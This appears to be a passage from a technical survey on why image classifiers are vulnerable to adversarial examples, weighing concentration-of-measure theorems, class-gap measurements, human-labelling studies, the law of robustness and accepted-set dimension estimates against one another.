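The theorem by Fawzi and his co-authors about image generators has trouble with classes that are far apart. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models*, avoided this by using a separate smooth generator for each class. If a classifier gets a share α of a class wrong, and a step between codes moves the picture at most *L* times as far, then the share of the class open to attack is at least

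Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε/*L*),

apart from a small allowance for codes where the generator is less smooth. This is the inequality for Gaussian data again, with the attacker's step divided by *L*.

They applied it to generated digits and to generated pictures of ten kinds of object, including airliners, goldfinches and tabby cats, reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. *L* was roughly 10 to 15 for the objects, so a step of 2 in the picture guarantees only a small step in the code. For classifiers with a 15% error rate, the theorem's upper bound on robust accuracy was 81.8% against ℓ2 changes of up to 2. Two robust networks trained on the same kind of pictures reached 47.1% and 49.1%. For changes of up to 3, the bound was 80.0% and the networks reached 23.4% and 27.8%.

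Zhang and colleagues estimated *L* by trying random steps from random codes, which easily misses the direction in which a picture changes fastest. The true *L* is therefore probably larger, which would make the minimum vulnerability implied by the theorem even lower. A ceiling of 81.8% doesn't prove that any classifier can reach it, so they looked for evidence by restricting the attacker to pictures that the generators can produce. The same networks did much better under this restriction, and on the ten kinds of object they came close to the ceiling. A classifier that kept a network's errors on generated pictures and was right about all others would be as robust against an unrestricted attacker as the network was against the restricted one. Much of the networks' weakness thus came from pictures outside the generated set, as in the earlier experiment by Fawzi and his co-authors.

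### How little of the cube a class fills

The cube theorem of Shafahi and colleagues depends instead on how thinly a class spreads over the cube of all possible images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured this for photographs of 30 dishes, photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed, and pictures from ten image generators, all reduced to several sizes. They fitted a box around all the images of each class, with its sides aligned to the class's principal components, and wrote its volume as exp(−λ*n*), where *n* is the number of dimensions. A larger λ means a smaller box. If λ is 0.82, for example, the box has the same volume as a cube whose sides are 0.44 times as long as the full cube's.

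| Average λ | 32 × 32 | 48 × 48 | 64 × 64 | 96 × 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dish | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 |
| One kind of seed | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 |
| One image generator | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 |
| All dishes together | 0.65 | 0.96 | 1.26 | 1.86 |

At 32 by 32 pixels, the images of a typical dish fit into a box that fills about one part in 10¹⁰⁹⁴ of the cube. Pal and colleagues showed that a robust classifier requires this kind of localisation. The boxes of different dishes may still overlap, so the measurement doesn't show that the classes are far enough apart for such a classifier.

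The boxes are also unreliable. Each dish has only 500 photographs, and 500 points always lie in a flat slice of at most 499 dimensions, which has no volume in a 3,072-dimensional cube. The researchers therefore made 60 altered versions of each food photograph, and 100 of each seed photograph, by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering or compressing it. They describe this as a numerical device, not a faithful sample of the class. In many directions, the width of the box may reflect the editing more than the variety of real pizzas, and a new photograph of a pizza could easily fall outside it.

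The rise of λ with image size is especially hard to interpret. Images of 96 by 96 pixels have 27,648 dimensions, and about 30,000 images per class are barely enough to span them, so the fitted box is too narrow in many directions by chance. A rough calculation suggests that this would add about 0.4 to λ even for pure static. Some of the remaining rise probably resembles what happened with the enlarged digits. Neighbouring pixels are more alike in a larger picture of the same scene, which makes the box thinner without necessarily making the classes easier or harder to separate.

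These doubts matter much less for deciding whether the cube theorem explains anything. The density *U* of a class is at least 1 divided by the volume of its box. For an average dish at 32 by 32 pixels, the theorem then guarantees, at best, that the share of images open to attack is at least

1 − exp(0.82 × 3,072) · exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

The first exponent is about 2,519, so the guarantee stays below zero until ε reaches about 28.3. Two random points in the cube are only 22.6 apart. To move an image by 28.3, an attacker could change every value by half of the full range, which would leave little of the original image. The usual 8/255 change has an ℓ2 length of 1.74, and the theorem guarantees something at that distance only if λ is below about 0.004. Even if the measured rate were 200 times too high, the theorem would guarantee nothing about ordinary adversarial examples.

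Localisation removes the cube theorem as an explanation without proving that a robust classifier exists.

### Gaps between classes

A large enough gap between the classes would prove that a classifier can be both accurate and robust. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the ℓ∞ distance from each training image to the nearest training image with a different label. In CIFAR-10, the smallest such distance was 0.212, or about 54 brightness levels, and the smallest from a test image to a training image of another class was 0.220. If the classes themselves were this far apart, a classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest class would withstand any change of up to about 27 levels, more than three times the usual limit on adversarial changes.

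The gaps in other datasets were also larger than twice the usual limits, with a few exceptions. In the house-number dataset, one image appears twice with different labels and another is extremely noisy. With these three examples removed from the 73,257 used for training, the smallest distance is 0.094, three times the usual limit of 0.031. A selection of ImageNet photographs contained three pairs of duplicates and two very noisy images. No classifier can be right about both copies of an image with two different labels, but such cases are far too rare to explain why networks fail.

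However, this test would give much the same result for classes that touch. The "light" and "dark" static images, which differ only in their first value, have no gap between them. Yet in a sample of 60,000 such images, the closest two would almost certainly be more than 0.9 apart in ℓ∞ distance, because at least one of their 3,072 values would differ by that much. Wide gaps between samples are normal in high dimensions. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't establish robustness for every image the source could produce, but argue that close pairs must be rare because none appear in the test sets. The static images show that a sample can contain no close pairs even when many images lie close to the other class, if the sample is small compared with the space.

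### What people see in attacked photographs

Asking people to label altered images can test the gap more directly, because human judgment defines the correct labels. If people give an image the same label after a small change, no boundary between correct labels lies within that distance in that direction. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* reports such a test, which began as part of an attempt to predict how robust networks could become.

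The researchers adversarially trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on up to 100 million generated images. Curves fitted to the results predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 will level off at around 90%, however large the network and the dataset. Reaching that level with existing methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, which they estimate would take 25,000 of the leading chips of the time about 3,000 years. This is a very long extrapolation, since their best network needed only somewhat more than 10²¹ operations.

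To find out why the curves stopped short of 100%, the researchers showed three people the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong. The people then labelled the unaltered versions. On average, their accuracy was about 25% lower on the attacked images. GPT-4 labelled the attacked images too. The researchers counted an attacked image as still fitting its original label if at least two of the four labellers gave that label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. Of the 2,629 images, 727 failed this test. In 39% of those, the network and most of the people made the same mistake, such as choosing the same wrong animal. The others showed no clear object.

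If the three people would have labelled the remaining 7,371 attacked images correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.46%, close to where the curves level off. The match is suggestive, but the attack targeted the network, and one aimed at the people might have fooled them more often. The numbers are also rough because all three people were members of the research team.

The spoiled images give some support to the defence that a network's boundary might be only slightly misplaced. For about 7% of the test photographs, a change within 8/255 spoiled the original label for people, so the correct boundary, or at least a region of unclear pictures, must be nearby. Many of a very robust network's failures are of this kind, but most aren't. Its 2,629 failures include about 632 photographs that it already got wrong before the attack. Even if none of these overlap with the 727 spoiled images, 1,270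 photographs remain, about one test photograph in eight, that the network got right before the attack and wrong afterwards, even though they still fit their label.

The defence fails almost completely for undefended networks. Attackers can fool them on every photograph with changes of up to 8/255, and much smaller changes are usually enough. The same paper cites earlier experiments in which attacks on ordinary networks could mislead people, but only when they had very little time to look. Attacks on robust networks can mislead people even when they have longer. The changes that fool an ordinary network therefore mostly don't move the image towards anything that people would call a different object.

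### The best robust accuracy so far

*VanillaBench* compares the networks on the public leaderboard RobustBench. According to the paper, the most robust one reaches 75.28%, only slightly above the earlier network's 73.71%, and scores 93.6% on unaltered photographs. (Some chart captions in the paper give a maximum of 64%, but its text contradicts them.) The 98 defended CIFAR-10 networks average 53.44%. The average is 32.12% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes instead of ten, and 46.69% on ImageNet, where the limit is only 4/255.

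The leading CIFAR-10 network misclassifies 6.4% of photographs without an attack and another 18.3% under attack. If its errors lay in a half-space like the one found for CIFAR-10, an attack would raise its error rate by only one or two percentage points.

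## How trained networks become vulnerable as dimension grows

The distribution of photographs does not force networks to be as fragile as they are, but the number of dimensions can also affect their fragility through the functions they compute. The oldest explanation of this kind uses only arithmetic.

### Many small changes to one sum

Goodfellow and colleagues started from a very simple classifier. It multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the results, and chooses a label according to whether this sum, the score, is above a threshold. An attacker who may change each value by up to ε does best to raise every value with a positive weight and lower every value with a negative one. The score then changes by

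ε · (|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*w*ₙ|).

Suppose every weight is 1 or −1, and the input values vary independently, each with a standard deviation of a quarter of the full range. Across ordinary inputs, these variations largely cancel, so the score's standard deviation grows only with √*n*. The attacker's changes all push the score in the same direction, so their effect grows with *n*.

| Number of input values | Standard deviation of the score | Change from an 8/255 attack | Attack in standard deviations |
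|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| 3,072 | 13.9 | 96 | 7.0 |
| 150,528 (224 × 224 pixels) | 97 | 4,722 | 49 |

With 3,072 values, the attack can reverse almost any decision. If each value instead moved up or down by 8/255 at random, the score would typically change by only 1.7, about an eighth of a standard deviation.

Whether the attack causes a mistake depends on the correct rule. If that rule is average brightness, the weights should be equal, and an attack that raises every value may change the true class. If only the first value matters, as with the "light" and "dark" images, all the other weights should be zero. The linear account therefore explains mistakes only where a classifier gives weight to values that the correct rule ignores or uses differently.

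*Mathematical theory of deep learning* treats the case where the correct rule, like the classifier, is linear. If the classifier's boundary lies at a large angle to the correct one, an attacker can cross the classifier's boundary without crossing the correct one. The required step is short in high dimensions because an input's distance from a randomly oriented flat boundary through the origin is typically at most about 1/√*n* of the input's length, where *n* is the dimension.

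Many real networks consist largely of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Such a network is not linear overall, but it is linear within each of a huge number of small regions. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its attacked copy did not lie in the same region, which refutes a strict version of the linear account that assumes they do. The path to the attacked copy also crossed significantly more regions than a path in a random direction. But a function made of many short straight pieces can still rise steadily along the whole path, which is enough for many small changes to add up.

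### Networks with random weights

Networks are already vulnerable before training, when their weights are usually random. Daniely and Shacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ2 Adversarial Perturbations*, studied networks whose weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution. They proved that, for most such networks, a small ℓ2 change to a given input reverses the sign of the output. Their proof required each layer to be much narrower than the one before. Bartlett and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, largely removed this requirement by showing that such networks compute functions that are very close to linear.

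A linear score with random weights shows the mechanism. If each of 3,072 weights has a standard deviation of 1/√3,072, the weight vector has a length of about 1. Moving an image by 0.5 in the steepest direction then changes the score by about 0.5. A uniform mid-grey image has a length of 27.7, but its score is typically about 0.5 because the random weights mostly cancel. A change of about 2% of the image's length can therefore reverse the score's sign.

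Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, gives a proof that does not need the network to be nearly linear. It applies isoperimetry to rotations of the input. In the simplest case, every unit in the first layer reads the whole input, and the proof runs as follows:

1. Rotating a set of random Gaussian weights produces another set that was equally likely. Giving a fixed input to a random network is therefore equivalent to giving a randomly rotated input to a fixed network.
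2. Suppose the network is odd, meaning that reversing the sign of every input value reverses the sign of the output. Then its positive and negative outputs are equally common among the rotated inputs.
3. Rotations in high dimensions show concentration of measure, so almost every rotated input is close to one with the opposite sign.
4. The original input is therefore very probably close to an input with the opposite sign.

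For this simple case, Lévy's inequality implies that in 3,072 dimensions, the output of at least 99% of random networks changes sign within a distance of 5.6% of the input's length.

The theorem requires only the first layer to be random. The later layers can be anything, as long as they have not been adjusted to the first. Training adjusts all the layers together, so the theorem does not cover trained networks.

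The full theorem also covers convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at many positions in an image. For these networks, the relevant dimension is the number of values at each position. A colour photograph has three values per pixel, too few for a useful guarantee. A first layer that takes separate patches of 16 by 16 pixels has 768 values per patch, which is more promising.

A random network hasn't learned any concepts, so a badly learned concept can't explain its fragility. Its outputs also have no correct values, so a change of sign isn't a mistake. This fragility can explain adversarial examples only if some of it remains after training.

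### Directions in which the data never vary

Some of the initial weights can survive training in directions in which the training data have no component. Suppose the linear score measures brightness from mid-grey, and 2,500 of its 3,072 input values are exactly mid-grey, and therefore zero, in every training image. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the corresponding values in the training images, so these 2,500 weights keep their initial values.

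If the unused weights started with a standard deviation of 1/√3,072, an attacker who changes only the 2,500 input values they multiply, each by up to 8/255, can move the score by about 1.1. This reverses the label if training has given the two classes scores of 1 and −1. The calculation doesn't use the labels, so the weakness would arise whatever concept the network was learning. A penalty on large weights would remove the weakness by shrinking the unused weights towards zero.

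Melamed and colleagues (2023) studied this kind of leftover steepness in two-layer networks. Daniely cites their work as a proof that adversarial examples exist in trained networks as well as random ones.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, tested the effect of unused directions. They placed 1,000 training points on each of two concentric circles, with radii 1 and 3, then added dimensions in which every point had the value 0. On average over 20 rounds of training, the networks became steadily easier to fool as the number of added dimensions grew.

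A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training point, made almost no errors on the same attacked points. Moving a point in the added dimensions increases its squared distance to every training point by the same amount, so its nearest training point doesn't change. The extra dimensions therefore didn't make the task harder for a suitable classifier.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also measured the directions of the attacks. With 500 extra dimensions, 93% of the changes were within 10 degrees of perpendicular to the circle. This is weak evidence that attacks exploit the unused directions, because a random change in such a space would almost always be that close to perpendicular, and steps directly towards the other circle also count as perpendicular. The steady loss of robustness and the success of the nearest-neighbour classifier are much better evidence.

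Adversarial training did not solve the problem. In a second experiment, the classes were two flat squares, 2 apart, so the best boundary would withstand any change of less than 1. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained networks on attacks that moved each of 450 training points by up to 1. They still found errors at distances below 1, and the errors appeared closer to the data as they added dimensions.

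Balls of radius 1 around the training points cover both squares but very little of the surrounding space in which an attacker can move. With 500 dimensions, the paper's formula implies that the balls contain at most about 0.6% of the region within distance 1 of a square. A network can therefore classify every point in the balls correctly and still misclassify much of the rest of that region. More training points improved robustness, but the nearest-neighbour classifier was perfectly robust with only the original 450.

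The nearest-neighbour classifier does not prevent all adversarial examples. An attack designed for it succeeded on MNIST digits, though many of the altered digits began to look like the digit the classifier reported. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell took this resemblance as a sign that the classifier's boundaries were closer to those people draw.

### What errors under random noise reveal

A network's errors under random noise can help predict how close its nearest adversarial example is. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value of an image, and suppose that the classifier then errs with probability μ. If the boundary is flat, only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and this part is a single draw from a bell curve. The nearest error therefore lies at a distance of

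−σ · Φ⁻¹(μ).

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a classifier that errs on 1% of noisy copies of an input when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The nearest error is then 0.23 away from the original input. In 3,072 dimensions, the noise has a length of about 5.54, so the nearest error is about 24 times closer than a typical noisy copy.

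They compared this prediction with several networks trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused a 1% error rate and used an attack to search for the nearest error. Most results were close to the prediction for a flat boundary. An adversarially trained network differed the most, with errors farther away than predicted.

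In one example, the network classified 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle when σ was 0.08. The formula predicts that the nearest image classified as a poodle is 0.246 away from the original, and an attack found one at 0.189. An attack allowed to produce any wrong label found a much closer error, at 0.024, where the network classified the image as an indri, a kind of lemur.

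Ford and colleagues also applied the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality to the noisy copies, which requires no assumption about photographs because the added noise is Gaussian. If σ is 0.1 and a classifier errs on 1% of the copies, at least half of the copies are within 0.23 of an error, whatever the shape of the classifier's boundary. The usual 8/255 change has a length of 1.74. To keep half of the copies farther than that from any error, the classifier would need an error rate below one in 10⁶⁷.

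Premise G1 of the geometric reply therefore holds exactly for noisy copies of any photograph. But the inequality doesn't explain why the network misclassifies some of those copies. Ford and colleagues note that networks are clearly worse than people at recognising noisy pictures, so many of these errors are real disagreements with human judgment.

The flat-boundary formula also explains how a network can withstand large random noise but not a tiny change chosen to fool it. The table shows how often Gaussian noise would push an image across a flat boundary.

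| Length of the noise, as a multiple of the distance to the boundary | 3,072 dimensions | 150,528 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 1 in 70 million | less than 1 in 10³⁰⁰ |
| 24 | 1% | less than 1 in 10⁵⁷ |
| 167 | 37% | 1% |

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) looked for this pattern in practice in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*. They trained networks to tell apart pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, with a typical test accuracy of 95.8%. A simple attack could fool the networks on about 90% of test images. For each of those images, they also tried 2,000 random changes, each up to five times as large as the attack's change. The network misclassified only 2.6% of the images under any of these random changes.

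At ten times the attack's length, however, 2,000 random changes succeeded on 40.6% of images. If the boundaries were flat and the attack had found the nearest errors, the random changes should have succeeded on only about one image in 30,000. Either the boundaries bend towards the images or the attack missed closer errors. The second is quite plausible, because random successes would be common if a flat boundary were half as far away. For two ImageNet networks, random changes ten times as long as the attack's succeeded on only 2.5% and 1.4% of images, which is consistent with their inputs having many more dimensions.

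Random noise is therefore a poor way to search for adversarial examples in high dimensions. Sutton and colleagues also found that training with noise reduced accuracy considerably without making the CIFAR-10 networks much harder to attack. In experiments by Ford and colleagues, however, training with noise moved the nearest errors further away on average, though less than adversarial training did.

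### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, connect a network's vulnerability to its size. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant *L*, the largest ratio of a change in the output to the change in the input that caused it. If *L* is small, a small change to the input can't change the output much.

Suppose that a network has *p* parameters and that its training set contains *m* examples with *n* input values each. The labels include some random errors, and the network fits them more closely than it could by learning only the predictable part. In units where a typical input has a length of about 1, the law states that *L* must then be at least of the order of

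√(*mn*/*p*).

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so *mn* is about 154 million. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a network with 50,000 parameters would need an *L* of about 55 to fit the labels. Reducing *L* to about 1 would require 154 million parameters.

The proof assumes a form of isoperimetry: for any function with Lipschitz constant *L*, the probability that its value differs from its average by more than *t* is at most 2·exp(−*nt*²/(2*cL*²)), where *c* is a constant. The argument is simplest if the labels are random, each either 1 or −1:

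1. A smooth function is close to its average on almost all inputs. It can't be near 1 on a large share of them and near −1 on another large share, so at least one of these two sets has a probability of at most about exp(−*n*/*L*²).
2. The training set contains many examples with each label. The chance that one particular function fits them all is therefore at most about exp(−*mn*/*L*²).
3. A network with *p* parameters can represent only about exp(*p*) functions that differ noticeably from each other.
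4. Unless *p* is at least about *mn*/*L*², probably none of these functions fits the data.

The law depends only on the random part of the labels, so it holds whatever concept the rest of them express. It doesn't cover labels without random errors, which a small and smooth network might fit perfectly. Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping training before the network fits the errors could also avoid the problem.

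High dimension does not rule out a smooth fit either. Random inputs are far apart, so one can place a gentle bump at each training point and give it the right height. This takes only *m*(*n* + 1) parameters, about as many as the law requires.

Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with real networks by replacing the number of pixels with a smaller "effective dimension", because photographs do not vary freely in every direction. This gives an estimate of 1 to 10 million parameters for a robust network on MNIST. In earlier experiments, MNIST networks became robust at 200,000 to 3 million. For ImageNet, the estimate is 10 to 100 billion, while the robust networks of the time had at most about 1 billion. They call these comparisons highly speculative, partly because nobody knows the right effective dimension.

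Later work shows how much the original bound depends on isoperimetry. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, proved a law for any data in a bounded region, but it guarantees only that *L* is at least of the order of √(*m*/*p*), without the factor √*n* that makes high dimension harmful. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) recovers the original bound by assuming a weaker form of concentration and an extra condition on the network's capacity. These assumptions may still be too strong for photographs, whose error regions can grow very slowly.

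A large *L* also doesn't prove that a classifier is fragile. The steepest point could be far from any real image, and multiplying every score by ten makes *L* ten times larger without changing any labels. *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes extensions of the law to the losses commonly used to train classifiers. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) replaces *L* with the average distance from an input to the classifier's boundary. Its law again implies that fitting noisy labels while keeping this distance large takes about *mn* parameters.

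Even that many parameters may not make a classifier robust. Any classifier that splits Gaussian data into two equal classes has a boundary close to most inputs, however many parameters it has. Extra parameters can help much only if one class is rare or the data form separate clusters. Von Berg and colleagues say their framework extends to clustered data.

In their experiments, the decision boundaries of wider networks did lie further from the images on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. But the fully connected CIFAR-10 networks classified only about half of the test images correctly, so these results are weak evidence about networks that recognise objects well.

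### The same pictures at higher resolution

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also used their collections of dishes, seeds and generated pictures to test how dimension affects trained networks. They reduced the pictures in each collection to four sizes, with sides of 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels. For each collection and size, they combined four network designs with four treatments: ordinary training, adversarial training, and two methods that clean the picture before classifying it. This gave 192 trained networks.

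They then measured the smallest change that fooled each network on 90% of the pictures it had classified correctly. They reported the mean squared change per input value. Multiplying this by the number of values and taking the square root gives the ℓ2 length. The table shows the results for an adversarially trained ResNet50, which was the most robust network on the dishes at every size.

| Side in pixels | Input values | Mean squared change | ℓ2 length | ℓ2 length if it grew with the side |
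|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 12,288 | 0.000316 | 1.97 | 1.97 |
| 128 | 49,152 | 0.000149 | 2.71 | 3.94 |
| 256 | 196,608 | 0.0000865 | 4.12 | 7.88 |
| 400 | 480,000 | 0.0000568 | 5.22 | 12.3 |

The attacker needed a fainter change at higher resolution. The typical change to each value fell from about 4.5 brightness levels out of 255 at 64 pixels to about 1.9 at 400 pixels, and the mean squared change fell by a factor of 5.6. The total (ℓ2) length of the change nevertheless grew from 1.97 to 5.22, so someone who measured only that length would conclude that the larger pictures were harder to attack.

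The last column shows the growth that the theorem about enlarged digits would predict. That theorem concerns pictures with duplicated pixels, whereas larger photographs contain extra detail, but half of its proof still applies. A classifier for 256 by 256 pictures could average each block of 4 by 4 pixels and pass the result to the network trained on 64 by 64 pictures. This combined classifier would withstand changes four times as long as the smaller network does, or about 7.9. The network trained on the larger pictures withstood only 4.1.

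This comparison is approximate, because Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank their pictures by a slightly different method, and their attacks may have missed smaller changes that would also have fooled the networks. The combined classifier would also be only as accurate as the 64-pixel network. Still, the gap suggests that much of the extra fragility comes from how networks use the added detail, since discarding that detail would make them more robust. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether geometry, the data or the networks are mainly responsible.

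Results from one of their four designs give another reason to doubt that the number of dimensions is the direct cause. This design resizes every picture to 224 by 224 pixels before classifying it with CLIP, an existing image network, so the network always receives the same number of values. Yet with ordinary training on the dishes, the mean squared change needed to fool this design also fell, by a factor of 6.5 between the smallest and largest pictures. Attackers can probably make finer patterns in larger pictures, and the resizing may make some pixels count more than others.

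Forcing a particular wrong label was not much harder than causing any error. For the most robust networks on the dishes, it required an ℓ2 change about 1.9 times as large at 64 pixels and 1.6 times as large at 400 pixels, averaged over the target labels.

The mean squared change fell as resolution increased in all three collections, so the trend isn't specific to one concept. The size of the fall varied by task, from about 6-fold for dishes to 15-fold for seeds and 22-fold for image generators, using the most robust network at each size. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that the effect may be strongest where networks must rely on weak cues, as they probably do when identifying which generator made a picture.

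## What networks accept as members of a class

The evidence so far concerns images that differ only slightly from a photograph. The gross version of the concept-divergence argument also depends on how many inputs in the whole space a network and people classify differently. Salvatore and colleagues looked for disagreements far from any photograph and used high-dimensional geometry to support the argument rather than rebut it.

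### Searching for cats in static

A network's accepted set for "cat" is every possible image that the network classifies as a cat with more than 90% confidence. To sample this set, Salvatore and colleagues start from random noise, with each pixel value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They repeatedly change the image in the direction that most raises the network's confidence in "cat", clipping values to keep them between 0 and 1, and stop when the confidence passes 90%.

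They then estimate how many dimensions the accepted set has, using samples of up to a million images. One estimate, the participation ratio, uses the variances λ₁, …, λₙ of the sample along its principal components:

(λ₁ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + … + λₙ²).

If the images vary equally in *k* directions and not at all in the others, this estimate equals *k*. The other estimate compares each image's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours in the sample. In a space with many dimensions these two distances are almost equal, so a ratio close to 1 indicates a high dimension. This second estimate is too low unless the sample is enormous, so for the accepted sets it gives only a lower bound.

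| Network | Values per image | Accepted set: participation ratio | Accepted set: neighbour estimate | Photographs of one class: the same two estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | at least 500 | about 10 and 20 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 | at least 150 | about 10 and 24 |
| CLIP, small images of cats | 3,072 | 2,650 | at least 412 | 10 and 21 |
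| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | at least 3,450 | about 20 and 45 |

CLIP scores how well an image matches a text. Photographs of cats typically score about 0.3 for a vague description such as "an image of a cat", and static scores about 0.25. Salvatore and colleagues set a threshold of 0.6 and still found images that met it by starting from static. They also replaced the description with a string of random letters, and the set of images that matched it had about as many dimensions as the set that matched "a photo of a bedroom".

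Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, which is the basis for the claim of "exponential misalignment" between networks and people. The hypothesis is that this misalignment causes adversarial examples. If the images a network accepts as cats fill nearly the whole space, every photograph of a dog must be close to one of them. The hypothesis predicts that more robust networks have accepted sets with fewer dimensions, and this held across 18 CIFAR-10 networks and a smaller group of ImageNet networks.

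### From dimension to distance

To show how dimension could affect distance, Salvatore and colleagues replace the accepted set with a solid ellipsoid. It has *d* dimensions in a space of *D* dimensions, and its centre is a random point in the cube of possible images. If *R* is the root mean square of its half-axes, the squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid averages about

(*D* − *d*)/6 + max(0, √(*d*/6) − *R*)².

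The first term covers the directions in which the ellipsoid has no width, each of which adds 1/6. The second covers the remaining directions, where the image may lie beyond the ellipsoid's edge. In their simulation with 3,072 dimensions, the squared distance fell from about 500 for an ellipsoid with few dimensions to about 50 for one with all 3,072. The approximate formula gives about 11 for the latter. The squared distance between two random images is 512.

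A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, still four times the length of the usual 8/255 change. Getting even that close requires a huge ellipsoid. The half-axes in the simulation range from 6 to 30, so the full-dimensional ellipsoid has more than 10²⁷⁰ times the volume of the cube that is supposed to contain the accepted set. Dimension alone is a poor guide to how close a set is to other images. A ball of radius 0.01 also has all 3,072 dimensions, but by the formula a random image is about 22.6 away from it.

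### What the comparison measures

The most serious problem is that Salvatore and colleagues compare all the images a network would accept as members of a class with a sample of photographs, when the proper comparison is with all the images people would accept. People still recognize a cat in a photograph with faint noise in every pixel value. The set of images that people accept as cats therefore extends a little way in all 3,072 directions around every clear photograph, so strictly speaking it has 3,072 dimensions too.

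The participation ratio gives little weight to faint noise, but a cat can also remain recognisable amid stronger noise. If we placed CIFAR-10 photographs of cats, 32 pixels wide, in the middle of a 224-pixel field of static, people would still see a cat in most of them. If the photographs have a participation ratio of 10 and their pixel values have a standard deviation of a quarter of the range, the combined pictures have a ratio of about 33,000. That is far more than the roughly 20 for full-size photographs, but well below CLIP's 135,000.

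The estimates for networks also depend on where the search starts. Undefended networks classify static as a cat with high confidence after only a slight change, so the images in the sample are almost the same as the static they started from. A million images of pure static would have a measured participation ratio of about 3,063, practically the same as the 3,060 for the accepted set. If the search had started from photographs of dogs, it would usually have found images in the same accepted set, because a change of at most 8/255 is usually enough to make an undefended network classify a dog as a cat with high confidence. But the participation ratio of those images would be close to that of the original dog photographs, around 10.

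This also weakens the evidence from the 18 networks. Salvatore and colleagues report that the distance from static to the accepted set is larger when the set has fewer dimensions, and they count this as a second successful prediction. But some of this correlation is built into the method, because a search that barely moves keeps the high dimension of its starting points, while one that moves far can lose it. The 90% threshold is also stricter for robust networks, whose typical confidence is only 60% to 70% even on photographs they classify correctly, so their accepted sets may be smaller partly because their confidence is lower on all images.

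An earlier method had the opposite result. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) started from a photograph of one class and searched for an image that the network assigned to another class with at least 50% confidence, allowing changes only along a limited number of random directions. For a CIFAR-10 network, the search always needed fewer than 72 directions, which they interpret as more than 3,000 dimensions for each class. By this measure, networks whose classes had more dimensions were more robust to random noise and other common distortions. The paper didn't compare robustness to attacks, so the two results could both be right, but together they make it hard to treat a high dimension as a sign of a bad concept.

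Finally, dimension is a poor measure of volume. In 3,072 dimensions, a cube with sides of 0.04 has about 10⁹²⁵ times the volume of a cube with sides of 0.02, though both have the same dimension. A set could also consist of thin threads that pass close to every image but fill almost none of the space. These estimates therefore don't establish that the set of images the network accepts is exponentially larger than the set humans accept, though it may well be.

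### Confident labels on static

Even granting these objections, for almost any image of static there is a similar one that still looks like static to people but that an undefended network confidently calls a cat. CLIP scores some of these images twice as high as real photographs of cats.

Only the most robust networks begin to produce images that people recognise. Among the images that Salvatore and colleagues show for a network with 71% robust accuracy, the horse, dog and deer are recognisable, and these classes had the lowest participation ratios. For a network with 43% robust accuracy, every image looked like noise. Adversarial training evidently changes what a network accepts far from the photographs as well as close to them.

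Concentration of measure can explain part of this. Static is spread evenly over the cube, which is the case the cube theorem covers. If a network accepts just one static image in a million as a cat, the inequality behind that theorem implies that at least half of all static images are within an ℓ2 distance of 1.9 of an accepted one. That is less than a tenth of the typical distance between two static images. Finding accepted images close to most static is therefore no sign that the network accepts a large share of static.

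But the theorem cannot explain why the network accepts any static at all. A classifier with the human concept of a cat would not label any static image a cat with 90% confidence, so there would be no set of accepted static images for the theorem to expand. The lack of a "none of these" label doesn't force the error either, because a network with ten labels could give each of them 10%. Networks are confident about static because ordinary training includes none and so never penalises that confidence. The geometric reply concerns errors near correctly classified inputs, so it doesn't address this disagreement with the human concept.

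The disagreement also appears inside networks, before they produce a label. A model metamer is an artificial image that produces nearly the same activity in one layer of a network as a given photograph. Feather and colleagues (2023) made such images for more than a dozen networks and asked people to sort them into 16 classes. According to the summary in *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025), images matched to early layers were somewhat recognisable, but those matched to deep layers looked like noise, and people classified them at close to chance. Adversarial training made the images more recognisable to people than the other remedies tested did, but people still recognised them less reliably than the networks did.

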